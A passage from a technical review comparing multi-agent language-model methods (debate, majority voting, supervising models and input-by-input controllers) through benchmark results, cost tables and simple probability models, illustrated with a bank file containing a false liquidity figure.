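| Majority vote, no debate | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |
| Decentralized, 2 rounds | 0.7377 | 0.6929 |
| Decentralized, 3 rounds | 0.7112 | 0.6788 |
| Decentralized, 5 rounds | 0.7050 | 0.6761 |
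| Sparse, 2 rounds | 0.7330 | 0.6990 |
| Sparse, 3 rounds | 0.7218 | 0.6791 |
| Sparse, 5 rounds | 0.7160 | 0.6752 |
| Centralized, 2 rounds | 0.6551 | 0.6094 |
| Centralized, 3 rounds | 0.6609 | 0.6053 |
| Centralized, 5 rounds | 0.6672 | 0.5670 |

Voting has the highest average for both models, beating the best debate by 3.1 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. With five agents, it takes five calls, compared with fifteen for initial answers followed by two rounds of debate. Longer decentralized and sparse debates did worse than short ones.

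Centralized debate was less accurate than a single call in all six averages. With Qwen, two rounds scored 0.4300 on arithmetic, compared with 0.8140 for one agent answering alone. Choi and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possibility is that when the central agent makes a mistake, its wrong answer replaces five answers at once. The central agent in this design merges answers to the same question and doesn't divide up the work, so the result is weak evidence about a hierarchy of specialists.

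With Qwen, the vote's overall lead over the two-round decentralized debate depends on arithmetic, where the vote scored 0.9900 and the debate 0.7600. Without that benchmark, the two nearly tie, with the debate averaging 0.7340 and the vote 0.7323. With Llama, the vote leads the best debate by more than two points even without arithmetic.

At least one version of debate beat the vote on five of Qwen's benchmarks and two of Llama's. Qwen scored 0.8567 on common sense after two rounds of decentralized debate, against 0.8300 for the vote, and 0.8162 on medicine after three rounds of sparse debate, against 0.7941. Llama's best debate on the paired replies scored 0.5400, against 0.4967 for the vote. But picking the best of nine versions after seeing the scores favours debate, and some of the leads are tiny. Debate's lead with Qwen on formal logic, 0.5556 against 0.5397, is two questions out of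 126.

Further tests gave similar results. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 0.9433 on school mathematics and the best debate 0.9400, and the two tied on sentence completion. With three GPT-4 agents, debate did slightly better than the vote on common sense, worse on arithmetic and the paired replies, and equally well on sentence completion. Giving the agents different professional roles helped debate on medicine, where it scored 0.8419 against 0.8235 for the vote, but the vote still won clearly on school mathematics.

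Debate may have beaten voting in some earlier studies partly because it produced answers in a tidier format. The automatic parser that extracts each agent's final answer can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its format. With the parser from the 2023 study by Du and colleagues, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 0.7533 to 0.6700. When Choi and colleagues instead told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 0.9400 to 0.8867.

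### Debate as an urn

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. They describe each agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives a particular answer is that answer's number divided by the total. For each answer the agent reads from another agent, it adds one to the matching number.

Suppose an agent's beliefs are (3, 2), with 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one. It gives the correct answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. In the model, it then reads five answers, its own and four from agents with the same beliefs. On average, three are correct and two are wrong, so its expected beliefs become (6, 4), which still gives a probability of 6/10, or 0.6.

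A single debate can change the belief in the correct answer, which rises to 7/10 if four of the five answers are correct and falls to 4/10 if only one is. Across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out.

The general proof is just as short. Let *p* be an agent's current probability of being right, *A* the sum of its belief numbers, and *m* the number of answers it reads. Its number for the correct answer is *pA*. If the agents it reads are also right with probability *p* on average, it expects to add *pm* to that number and *m* to the total, so

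$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{pA + pm}{A + m} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The model resembles Pólya's urn, where a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. An early draw makes the same colour more likely later, but on average no colour's share of the urn grows. Agents in a debate can likewise become more certain without becoming more accurate.

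Discussion can make the final vote less accurate in this model. Five independent agents, each with a 0.6 chance of being correct, produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, all five have read the same answers and hold the same new belief, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. A vote after that round is correct 66.7% of the time, averaged over all possible outcomes. Each agent is as accurate on average as before, but their errors are more closely correlated, so the vote corrects fewer of them.

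The theorem requires that the answers each agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This is true when identical agents all read one another's answers, but it fails for some networks and some mixtures of stronger and weaker models.

The theorem's most important assumption is that agents weigh answers, not reasons. If an analyst explains that the blogger copied the 64% from another bank, the message counts in the model as one answer for "the bank meets the minimum", the same as a message with no explanation. Yet supporters of debate expect it to work because agents can recognise the better argument. The theorem shows that discussion adds nothing, on average, if agents only count answers, but it can't show that real agents behave this way.

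Choi and colleagues therefore measured the five agents' average accuracy after each round, which should stay constant if the model is right. They call the results essentially flat, and on several benchmarks they were. Qwen's accuracy on sentence completion stayed between 0.7873 and 0.7900 over five rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 0.4937 to 0.4048. On arithmetic, single agents had scored 0.8140 but the first recorded value was 0.5400, so much of the loss seems to have come before the recorded rounds began. These agents didn't improve by listening to one another, and on some tasks they did worse than agents that merely count answers would have.

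### Giving some answers more weight

If debate fails because all answers count equally, one remedy is to give better answers more influence. Choi and colleagues first tested this by using an answer key to make agents keep any correct answer they gave. With this rule, Qwen's average after five rounds of decentralized debate rose to 0.8289, compared with 0.7691 for the vote. Real systems have no answer key, but the result shows how much debate could improve if agents kept their correct answers.

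They then used the majority answer in place of the key. In one version, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. After two rounds, these versions averaged 0.7625 and 0.7629. Both beat ordinary debate but fell just short of a majority vote on the first answers.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' ratings into account when they revise their answers. In the urn model, each answer then adds its confidence to the belief instead of adding one. For the earlier agent with beliefs (3, 2), three correct answers with a weight of 0.8 each and two wrong ones with 0.4 each raise its belief in the correct answer from 0.60 to 5.4/8.2, or 0.66. Zhu and colleagues prove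 that the expected belief in the correct answer rises whenever answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be correct. The effect reverses if the wrong answers are given with higher confidence. If the two weights in the example are exchanged, the agent's belief falls from 0.60 to 0.54.

Their second change is to sample ten answers and start the debate with five that include as many different answers as possible, so a correct answer is more likely to be present. This doesn't change how agents revise. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debate was only 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama.

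With both changes, debate beat majority voting for both models on all six benchmarks and on two separately scored subsets of one of them. On formal logic, Qwen scored 0.619 with debate and 0.548 with voting. Some gains were much smaller. On sentence completion, Llama scored 0.688 with debate and 0.686 with voting. The agents had trained on four of the six benchmarks, but debate also beat voting on the other two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama's score rose from 0.290 to 0.352.

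This is the best evidence so far that debate can do more than a vote, but the comparison is uneven. The debating agents had extra training and started from ten samples, while the vote used five agents without that training. The main results don't include a vote among the trained agents, which would show how much of the gain came from the discussion.

Other researchers change which messages the agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The filter returns only the chosen agents' numbers, so their messages reach the others unchanged. Each agent also sees the last majority answer and how uncertain each of the other agents was. In one arithmetic example, two agents answered 117 and one correctly answered 124. The group kept the wrong majority answer in ordinary debate but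 settled on 124 with the filter.

This could matter for Banco Norte if three websites copy the blogger's mistake. In ordinary debate, three agents that repeat the 64% have three times the influence of one that cites the filing. The filter can remove the repetition, but it is risky when the majority is right, because a mistaken minority then gets more attention than its share of the answers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with four agents on six benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when every agent could read all the selected messages.

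| Model | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.93 | 52.85 | 55.87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.37 | 54.28 | 64.02 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.30 | 72.23 | 74.37 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.52 | 68.87 | 71.08 |

Selecting messages beat the vote for all four models, by 1.1 to 5.9 points. Ordinary debate beat the vote for two models and lost to it for the other two, so which method is better depends on the model. The debate methods' leads are probably slightly overstated, because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each method, while a vote has only one result. All four models are small, so the findings are most useful to someone running cheap models and don't show how the methods would compare on the strongest models of 2026.

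An ensemble can also use confidence without any discussion. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. A group keeps most of its vote if its answers agree, while a divided group passes most of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. A minority can therefore win if its groups are more consistent than the majority's. On one philosophy question, six groups with the right answer beat ten with the wrong one. Over 12,032 questions, accuracy rose from 40.71% with an ordinary vote to 42.21%, a small but reliable gain that came entirely from the confidence weights. The method has the same weakness as confidence in debate: a group gains influence even when its answers agree because a false document misled them all.

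None of the benchmarks in these comparisons contains planted contradictions. They are mostly exam questions and arithmetic problems, where every agent has the same undisputed facts and any error comes from the model. The closest evidence on conflicting documents is from MADAM-RAG, where merging the first answers also produced most of the gain on the mixed dataset. The bank study tested an ensemble directly on contradictory inputs. With Banco Norte's file, the result of a vote depends on how often a single agent accepts the false passage. If each agent has a 60% chance of accepting the blog's figure of 64%, a vote of eleven will go against the filing about three times in four.

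## The case for a supervising model

A supervising model can open the source file and find that most of the workers misread it, which counting votes can't reveal. Suppose four specialists report on Banco Norte, and the liquidity specialist copies the filing's 104% as 140%. The market-risk specialist needs the same ratio for a stress calculation and copies it correctly. Neither reads the other's report, so neither can detect the discrepancy. The supervisor reads both, finds two values for one ratio, and can check the filing before it writes the rating. In a January 2026 summary of their work, Kim and colleagues call the supervisor a "validation bottleneck" because every worker's output has to pass through it before reaching the answer.

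When inputs contradict each other, the case for a supervising model rests on its ability to catch errors, but central control has other advantages. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, credits it with consistent planning and simpler message routing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tests a hierarchy in customer service because a customer needs a single agent to talk to, and independent agents would each hold a separate conversation.

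### How much checking can save

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple model of this. Each of *n* workers does a different part of a task and gets it wrong with probability *p*. A single uncaught error ruins the result, unlike in a vote, where the other agents can outvote one wrong answer. Without a supervisor, the team succeeds only if all *n* parts are right. If a supervisor catches a share *d* of the errors, a part goes wrong only when the worker errs and the supervisor misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). The team's chances of failure are therefore

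$$P_{\text{unchecked}} = 1 - (1-p)^n \qquad P_{\text{supervised}} = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If four workers are each wrong 10% of the time and nothing checks their work, the team fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. A supervisor that catches 70% of errors reduces each worker's effective error rate to 3%, and the team's failure rate to 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11.5%. That rate would be 18.5% if the supervisor caught half of the errors, and 3.9% if it caught 90%.

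Even with a supervisor, the team fails slightly more often than one worker does on one part. The supervisor would have to catch 74% of errors to lower the team's failure rate to 10%. A single agent wouldn't necessarily do better, because it would also have four chances to make a mistake if it did all four parts itself.

The formula assumes that workers err independently and that the supervisor is equally good at catching errors in every part. It also treats every caught error as corrected, and it leaves out the harm a supervisor does by rejecting correct work, for example by changing the market specialist's 104% to match the liquidity specialist's 140%.

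### When the supervisor shares the mistake

The 70% detection rate is useful only if the supervisor catches errors the workers actually make. In a related result, Banu lets the worker's errors and the supervisor's misses coincide. If the supervisor would miss an error with probability *q*, and ρ is the correlation between the two events, an error gets through with probability

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

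In the example, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.3. With no correlation, an error gets through 3% of the time, as before. With a correlation of 0.25, an error gets through 6.4% of the time and the four-worker team fails 23.4% of the time, which removes about half of the supervisor's benefit. At a correlation of about 0.51, the highest possible here, the supervisor misses every error the workers make and the team's failure rate returns to 34.4%.

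A supervisor built on the same model as its workers could easily behave this way. If a worker accepts the blog's 64% because the blog reads convincingly, the supervisor may accept it for the same reason. Banu points to an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. A supervisor from another model family may help, but a different kind of check is safer. For Banco Norte, a short program could divide the bank's liquid assets by its expected outflows and compare the result with the ratio in each report.

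The supervisor also has to receive the information that would reveal the conflict. Banu shows that the supervisor can recover anything the workers' outputs together determine, but this doesn't help if a specialist has already settled the conflict without reporting it.

A supervisor can also introduce its own errors. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* warns that it can become a single point of failure, which may be why centralized debate scored below a single call in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

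### Results on six benchmarks

The main evidence on hierarchies comes from a study by Kim and colleagues. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the 2026 revision covers 260 on six. A configuration is one model working in one arrangement on one benchmark. Most of the models date from 2025, and they range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

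The baseline is a single agent that can take up to ten steps and use tools, which makes it much stronger than a single call. The hierarchy has a supervisor and three workers, and runs for up to five rounds. In peer debate, three agents exchange messages for three rounds. The independent system also has three agents, but they don't communicate. A hybrid system is the hierarchy with some messages between workers. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement except the hybrid completed. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

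| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Hierarchy | Peer debate | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 | about 55 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 17.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 31.8 | about 32 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 | about 56 |
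| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 |

Supervision had its best result on Finance Agent, where the hierarchy completed 80.8% more tasks than the single agent, a gain of 28 percentage points. These tasks are easy to divide. In one example, the workers separately researched news, company filings and the effect on operations, and the supervisor combined their findings. But the independent agents gained about 20 points without a supervisor, so most of the improvement probably came from dividing the work. The hierarchy beat peer debate by only 2.2 points on this set of 50 questions.

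On PlanCraft, every team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Each action in the game changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so one agent can't make much progress without knowing what the others have done. Banu attributes the losses to handoffs, each of which requires messages and loses detail. In his illustration, one agent uses 300 tokens (words or parts of words) for a three-step software repair. Splitting the steps among three agents adds two handoffs at 45 tokens each, for a total of 390. The extra tokens are worthwhile only if a new agent contributes something that the first one couldn't.

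The hierarchy gained only 0.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 9.2% for peer debate. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on the same benchmark, the hierarchy helped more. GPT-5.2's score rose from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. Peer debate matched the hierarchy for GPT-5.2, did better for Gemini 3.0 Pro (50%), and did worse for Gemini 3.0 Flash (40%).

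Web research may not need a supervisor. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post their findings to a shared store and cite one another's messages, and performance keeps improving up to 128 agents. With Qwen3.5-9B on BrowseComp-Plus, 9% of correct answers with two agents and 24% with eight relied on another agent's message to identify a key document that the submitting agent had never opened. The citations were enough to identify useful messages without any agent ranking them.

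Averaged over the six benchmarks in the table, the hierarchy completed about 44% of tasks and the single agent 45.5%. Adding a supervisor therefore does not improve performance in general, though it can help a great deal when the work divides into separate parts.

Another experiment raises doubts about how much of that help comes from checking. Kim and colleagues built hierarchies that mixed a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. In all three families, a weak supervisor with strong workers did better on BrowseComp-Plus than a strong supervisor with weak workers (42% to 37% with Claude, 21% to 19% with GPT, and 23% to 18% with Gemini). The gaps are small, but if supervisors helped mainly by catching their workers' mistakes, one would expect the hierarchies with strong supervisors to do better.

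### The overhead of coordination

Kim and colleagues measure overhead as the percentage of extra reasoning turns a team takes compared with a single agent, so an overhead of 285% means almost four times as many turns.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Messages per turn | Successes per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 67.7 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 42.4 |
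| Peer debate | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 23.9 |
| Hierarchy | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 13.6 |

The hierarchy costs slightly more than peer debate, and the hybrid costs far more than either. Turns also grow faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fit the average number of turns *T* for *n* agents with

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though they fitted it to teams of at most four.

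The study is meant to give every arrangement the same amount of computation, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so arrangements that take more turns have fewer tokens for each. The single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and the hierarchy about 170. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on PlanCraft to this reduction, since an agent there needs most of its tokens to track the inventory.

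However, the last column of the table is inconsistent with equal token budgets. The single agent and the hierarchy had almost the same average success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token, so the hierarchy must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, extra computation may explain part of the hierarchy's gain on Finance Agent, and its losses on PlanCraft are worse than they appear because they came despite that extra computation.

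*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) argues that research on multi-agent systems rarely counts all the resources the supervisor uses, so some reported gains simply reflect greater resource use. The stricter customer-service test in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* counts the supervisor's planning against a fixed budget. Once that budget runs low, the system can only send messages to the customer.

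### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression that predicts scores from the model, the task and the arrangement. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where *z* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when *z* exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The exact position is uncertain, because the estimate of 0.040 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

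Kim and colleagues' own checks don't support their claim that this is their most robust finding. The threshold depends on how a single agent's score interacts with the number of agents. This interaction is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark, as its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105. The single agent's score by itself remains significant in the stricter tests, but its positive effect shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too.

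The individual scores support the threshold better, at least as a warning against adding a supervisor where one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues list results for nine models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, giving eighteen comparisons of 20 tasks each. The hierarchy did worse in all nine cases where the single agent scored 45% or more. Chance explains part of this, since an agent with a high score on only 20 tasks has often been lucky. A low single-agent score doesn't mean that a supervisor will help, since in the nine cases below 45% the hierarchy did better in five, tied in two and did worse in two.

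If the pattern holds, hierarchies will become less useful for a given task as models improve. The results for newer models on BrowseComp-Plus fit this, since GPT-5.2 had the highest single-agent score of the three and gained the least.

### Contradictions between agents

Kim and colleagues also looked for contradictions in what the agents wrote. They compared pairs of statements using BERTScore, which rates how closely two texts match in meaning, and labelled a pair contradictory if it scored below 0.3. A median of 2.3% of the content was contradictory in successful runs and 8.1% in failed runs. They take this as evidence that agents in successful runs converge on compatible findings.

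The measure is a poor test for contradiction because it detects differences in wording and topic more readily than incompatible facts. "The liquidity ratio is 104%" and "The liquidity ratio is 64%" are nearly identical, so they would probably score far above 0.3 and the method would miss the conflict. A sentence about bad loans and another about bond prices could score below 0.3 although both are true. The difference between 2.3% and 8.1% may mean only that agents in failed runs had drifted onto different subjects. Even if the contradictions were real, they could be a result of hard tasks rather than the cause of failure.

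The study's most direct support for the argument comes from a separate count of errors. This count includes logical contradictions, where an agent asserts that something is both true and false or draws a conclusion that conflicts with its own premises. The contradiction rate was between 12.3% and 18.7% for single agents, 16.8% for independent agents, 11.5% in peer debate and 9.1% in the hierarchy. The hierarchy also left out needed information less often, at 8.3%, compared with 11.2% in peer debate and 24.1% for independent agents. One would expect these results if supervisors catch inconsistencies. However, the gap between the hierarchy and peer debate is again small, which suggests that workers can do much of the checking themselves if they read one another's messages.

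### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for peer debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a hierarchy. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and even a system that failed on every task would fail less than twice as often.

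Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did during a run. The revised paper distinguishes them from a second measure, the ratio of a team's failure rate on whole tasks to a single agent's. Based on the paper's average success rates, that ratio is only about 1.2 for independent agents and 1.0 for the hierarchy. Many of the errors in the traces evidently did not affect whether the task succeeded.

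The trace figures also predict little about success. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own in the regression, and Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between arrangements. Banu cites the two figures as consistent with his model but warns against using them to estimate its detection rate. The figures couldn't fit the model directly anyway, because in it a team of three can amplify errors at most threefold.

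### A missing vote and missing contradictions

The independent system only joins its agents' outputs together, so one agent's wrong answer stays in the result even when the other two are right. A vote would usually discard that answer. The poor results for independent agents therefore provide little evidence about voting, the method that Choi and colleagues found so effective, and the study leaves open whether a supervisor would beat a vote that used the same amount of compute.

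None of the six benchmarks contains planted contradictions either. The conflicts that Kim and colleagues measured arose inside the systems, when agents misread something, lost information or reasoned badly. If the liquidity specialist writes 140% for 104%, for example, a supervisor can find the mistake by tracing the figure back to the filing. A false source is harder to catch. If a worker correctly copies the blog's 64%, tracing the figure leads the supervisor to a document that contains it. The supervisor then has to decide whether to trust the blog, which these benchmarks did not require.

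## The case for choosing the method input by input

Debate, voting and supervision each do well on some tasks and badly on others, so adaptive control chooses among them for each input. Because most inputs contain no serious conflict, a controller can answer those with little compute and use debate or supervision only for the rest.

Suppose 100 bank files arrive and ten of them contain a contradiction. A six-call debate on every file takes 600 calls. A controller that answers each file once, and adds the other five calls only for the ten contradictory files, takes 150. If it debates a share *r* of the files, it makes 1 + 5*r* calls per file on average. Accuracy may also rise, because debate sometimes moves agents away from a correct answer, and files that skip it avoid that risk. But the controller needs a signal that identifies which files to debate.

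### Confidence in the first answer

One possible signal is the model's own confidence. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, use it in four steps.

1. One agent answers. Its confidence score is the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If the model's provider hides these probabilities, the agent states a number from 0 to 1 instead.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the answer is final.
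3. Otherwise, two more agents answer. Each of the three then reads the other two answers, with their confidence scores, and revises its own.
4. A majority vote or a judge settles the final answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MUSR, a set of 756 questions about short stories such as murder mysteries. For the selective debates in the table, a vote decides the final answer.

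| Model | One answer | Vote of nine | Debate every time (6 calls) | Debate when unsure | Average calls when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.95 | 44.70 | 44.56 | 45.51 | 1.50 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.06 | 48.24 | 48.54 | 53.71 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.75 | 55.88 | 57.32 | 57.09 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.33 | 58.18 | 57.28 | 57.80 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.80 | 58.29 | 58.69 | 59.39 | 1.28 |

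Selective debate beat constant debate for four of the five models and used less than a third of the calls. But debate can't have caused all of the improvement over a single answer. Llama 3.3 averaged 1.02 calls per question, which means it debated only about three of the 756 questions, yet its score rose by 1.47 points, or about eleven questions. Something else, perhaps a difference in prompts, must explain most of that gain.

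An ablation on StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes-or-no questions, is less favourable to selective debate. Llama 3.1 got 163 right with selective debate, and 162 both when it never debated and when it always did. The test results match the scores Eo and colleagues report for the candidate confidence thresholds, so they seem to have chosen the threshold on these questions. The saving in calls is therefore much better established than any gain in accuracy.

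*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that brings in other models one at a time when the first is unsure. A leader answers alone, and a controller checks its confidence in the tokens of the final answer only. If any of those tokens had too low a probability, or the leader was too undecided at any of them, one peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a second peer offers support, and an expert may follow.

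On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% when the method was chosen for each problem, using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote of seven scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, a debate 74.8% with 11,800, and a single answer 80.0% with 700. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2%, so choosing the method for each problem mainly saved tokens compared with voting and debate.

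Yoa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement over the leader's own answer:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \ge P(\text{leader unsure}) \times \rho \times \delta$$

Here ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has a correct answer when the leader is unsure, and δ is the improvement from reading it. The bound assumes that consultation does no harm on average when no peer is right. The method's weakness is that the guaranteed gain is zero if the leader is always confident. On the same problems, answers with a confidence of 0.99 or more were still wrong 14.5% of the time.

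### Disagreement among the first answers

A controller can collect several answers first and start a debate only if they differ. *ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) does this with three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus). The models answer independently, and the controller skips the debate if enough of them agree. Otherwise they debate for up to three rounds, stopping once all three agree. The system then merges the answers, giving no weight to any response whose wording differs too much from the others.

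The program makes three calls when it skips the debate and up to twelve otherwise. The table compares the program with two fixed methods that use the same three models, on 200 questions from each benchmark. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Vote on first answers | Debate every time | Selective debate | Share debated | Correct when skipped | Correct when debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
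| Competition mathematics | 50.5 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 91.2 | 60.2 |
| School mathematics | 93.0 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 10.5 | 99.4 | 71.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 87.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 25.0 | 95.3 | 74.0 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 71.5 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 59.5 | 96.3 | 71.4 |

Selective debate did best on all four tests, but it saved few tokens where the models often disagreed. Compared with constant debate, it used only 10% fewer tokens on competition mathematics (23,070 per problem, down from 25,725) and about 18% fewer on the harder exam questions.

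Niu and Zhang describe the rule for skipping inconsistently. They say that two matching answers are enough, but they set the threshold at 0.67, slightly more than two out of three. The program probably required all three answers to match, since three capable models are unlikely to give three different answers to as many as a quarter of four-option questions.

Agreement worked much better than confidence as a trigger for debate. When Niu and Zhang used the models' stated confidence instead, the score on competition mathematics fell from 65.5% to 51.5%, barely above the score for voting without debate. The models may have reported high confidence so often that few debates began.

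The models still sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The system got 20 of the 200 MMLU questions wrong, and on seven of those the models had agreed from the start, so they never debated.

### What three votes can reveal

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested how well a controller could choose between voting and debate after three votes. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require facts from several passages, and 150 school mathematics problems. They allowed each method up to 960 output tokens per question, whether it was a single call, a vote of three or a seven-call debate between two agents and a moderator.

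The methods had the same limit but used different amounts of computation. On MuSiQue, Llama's vote typically produced 26 tokens and its debate 518. Llama also had to read the passages seven times for the debate, compared with three for the vote, so any advantage for debate comes with extra computation.

The best fixed method depended on the model and the task. Debate was best for Llama on MuSiQue, voting for Llama on mathematics and Ministral on MuSiQue, and a single call for Ministral on mathematics. A perfect selector, which uses whichever method turns out to be right on each question, would beat the best fixed method on MuSiQue by 14.0 points for Llama and 13.7 for Ministral.

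Some of that advantage is luck. If a model answers the same questions twice with random sampling, it will get different questions right each time, and a perfect selector would beat both runs even though they used the same method. No controller could predict those differences, so the 14-point advantage overstates what better selection could achieve.

The controller receives the three answers and measures their entropy,

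$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of votes for answer *a*. Entropy is 0 if all three votes match, 0.92 if they split two to one, and 1.58 if all three differ. The controller starts a debate only if entropy exceeds 1, which requires three different answers.

With this rule, Llama scored 45.0% on MuSiQue, against 43.7% for constant debate, and Ministral scored 50.7%, against 49.0% for voting. A perfect selector limited to voting and debate would score 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral, which is 11.0 and 7.3 points above the controller. The controller's small gains are also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for each model's gain includes zero, as would one for the combined estimate of 1.6 points.

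The controller also requires more model calls than Hu and colleagues estimate. They assume about 3.6 calls per question for Llama, but three votes on every question plus a seven-call debate on a quarter of them comes to an average of 4.75.

The next table shows why the controller gains so little. A repair is a question that the vote got wrong and the debate got right, and a spoiled answer is the reverse.

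| Model | Three votes | Questions | Vote correct | Debate correct | Repairs | Spoiled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Llama | Two to one | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| Llama | All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |
| Ministral | All the same | 98 | 74% | 70% | 5 | 8 |
| Ministral | Two to one | 109 | 52% | 45% | 8 | 16 |
| Ministral | All different | 93 | 19% | 25% | 14 | 9 |

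Of Llama's 47 repairs, 31 came from questions that the controller never sends to debate. The abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but 14 were two-to-one splits. The controller can't recover these repairs just by debating more often, because debate spoiled slightly more answers than it repaired after both unanimous votes and two-to-one splits, and nothing in the votes distinguishes the answers it repaired from those it spoiled.

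Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement among the votes can be used to predict where debate is safe, but not where it is useful. With Llama, debate replaced a correct voted answer with a wrong one on 14.2% of questions where the votes matched and 2.7% where they all differed. But voting gave the right answer on only about 12 of the 74 questions where the votes all differed, so debate had few correct answers to change. The results for Ministral don't fit the conclusion well. Debate replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 9.7% of questions where the votes all differed and 8.2% where they matched, and it corrected wrong answers more often where they differed.

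A simpler account, which fits both models, is that disagreement helps to identify wrong votes but barely predicts which of them debate can repair. In every group, debate repaired 25% to 28% of Llama's wrong votes and 15% to 20% of Ministral's.

More elaborate controllers did no better. Hu and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the entropy, the winning margin and the lengths of the question and passages, but 300 questions were too few to train them reliably. They also asked Llama to give one reason why each of its 127 unanimous answers might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all 127, including the 66 that were correct. The prompt may have caused this, but because the result was the same for every answer, it couldn't be used to choose between methods.

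### Three agents and one false document

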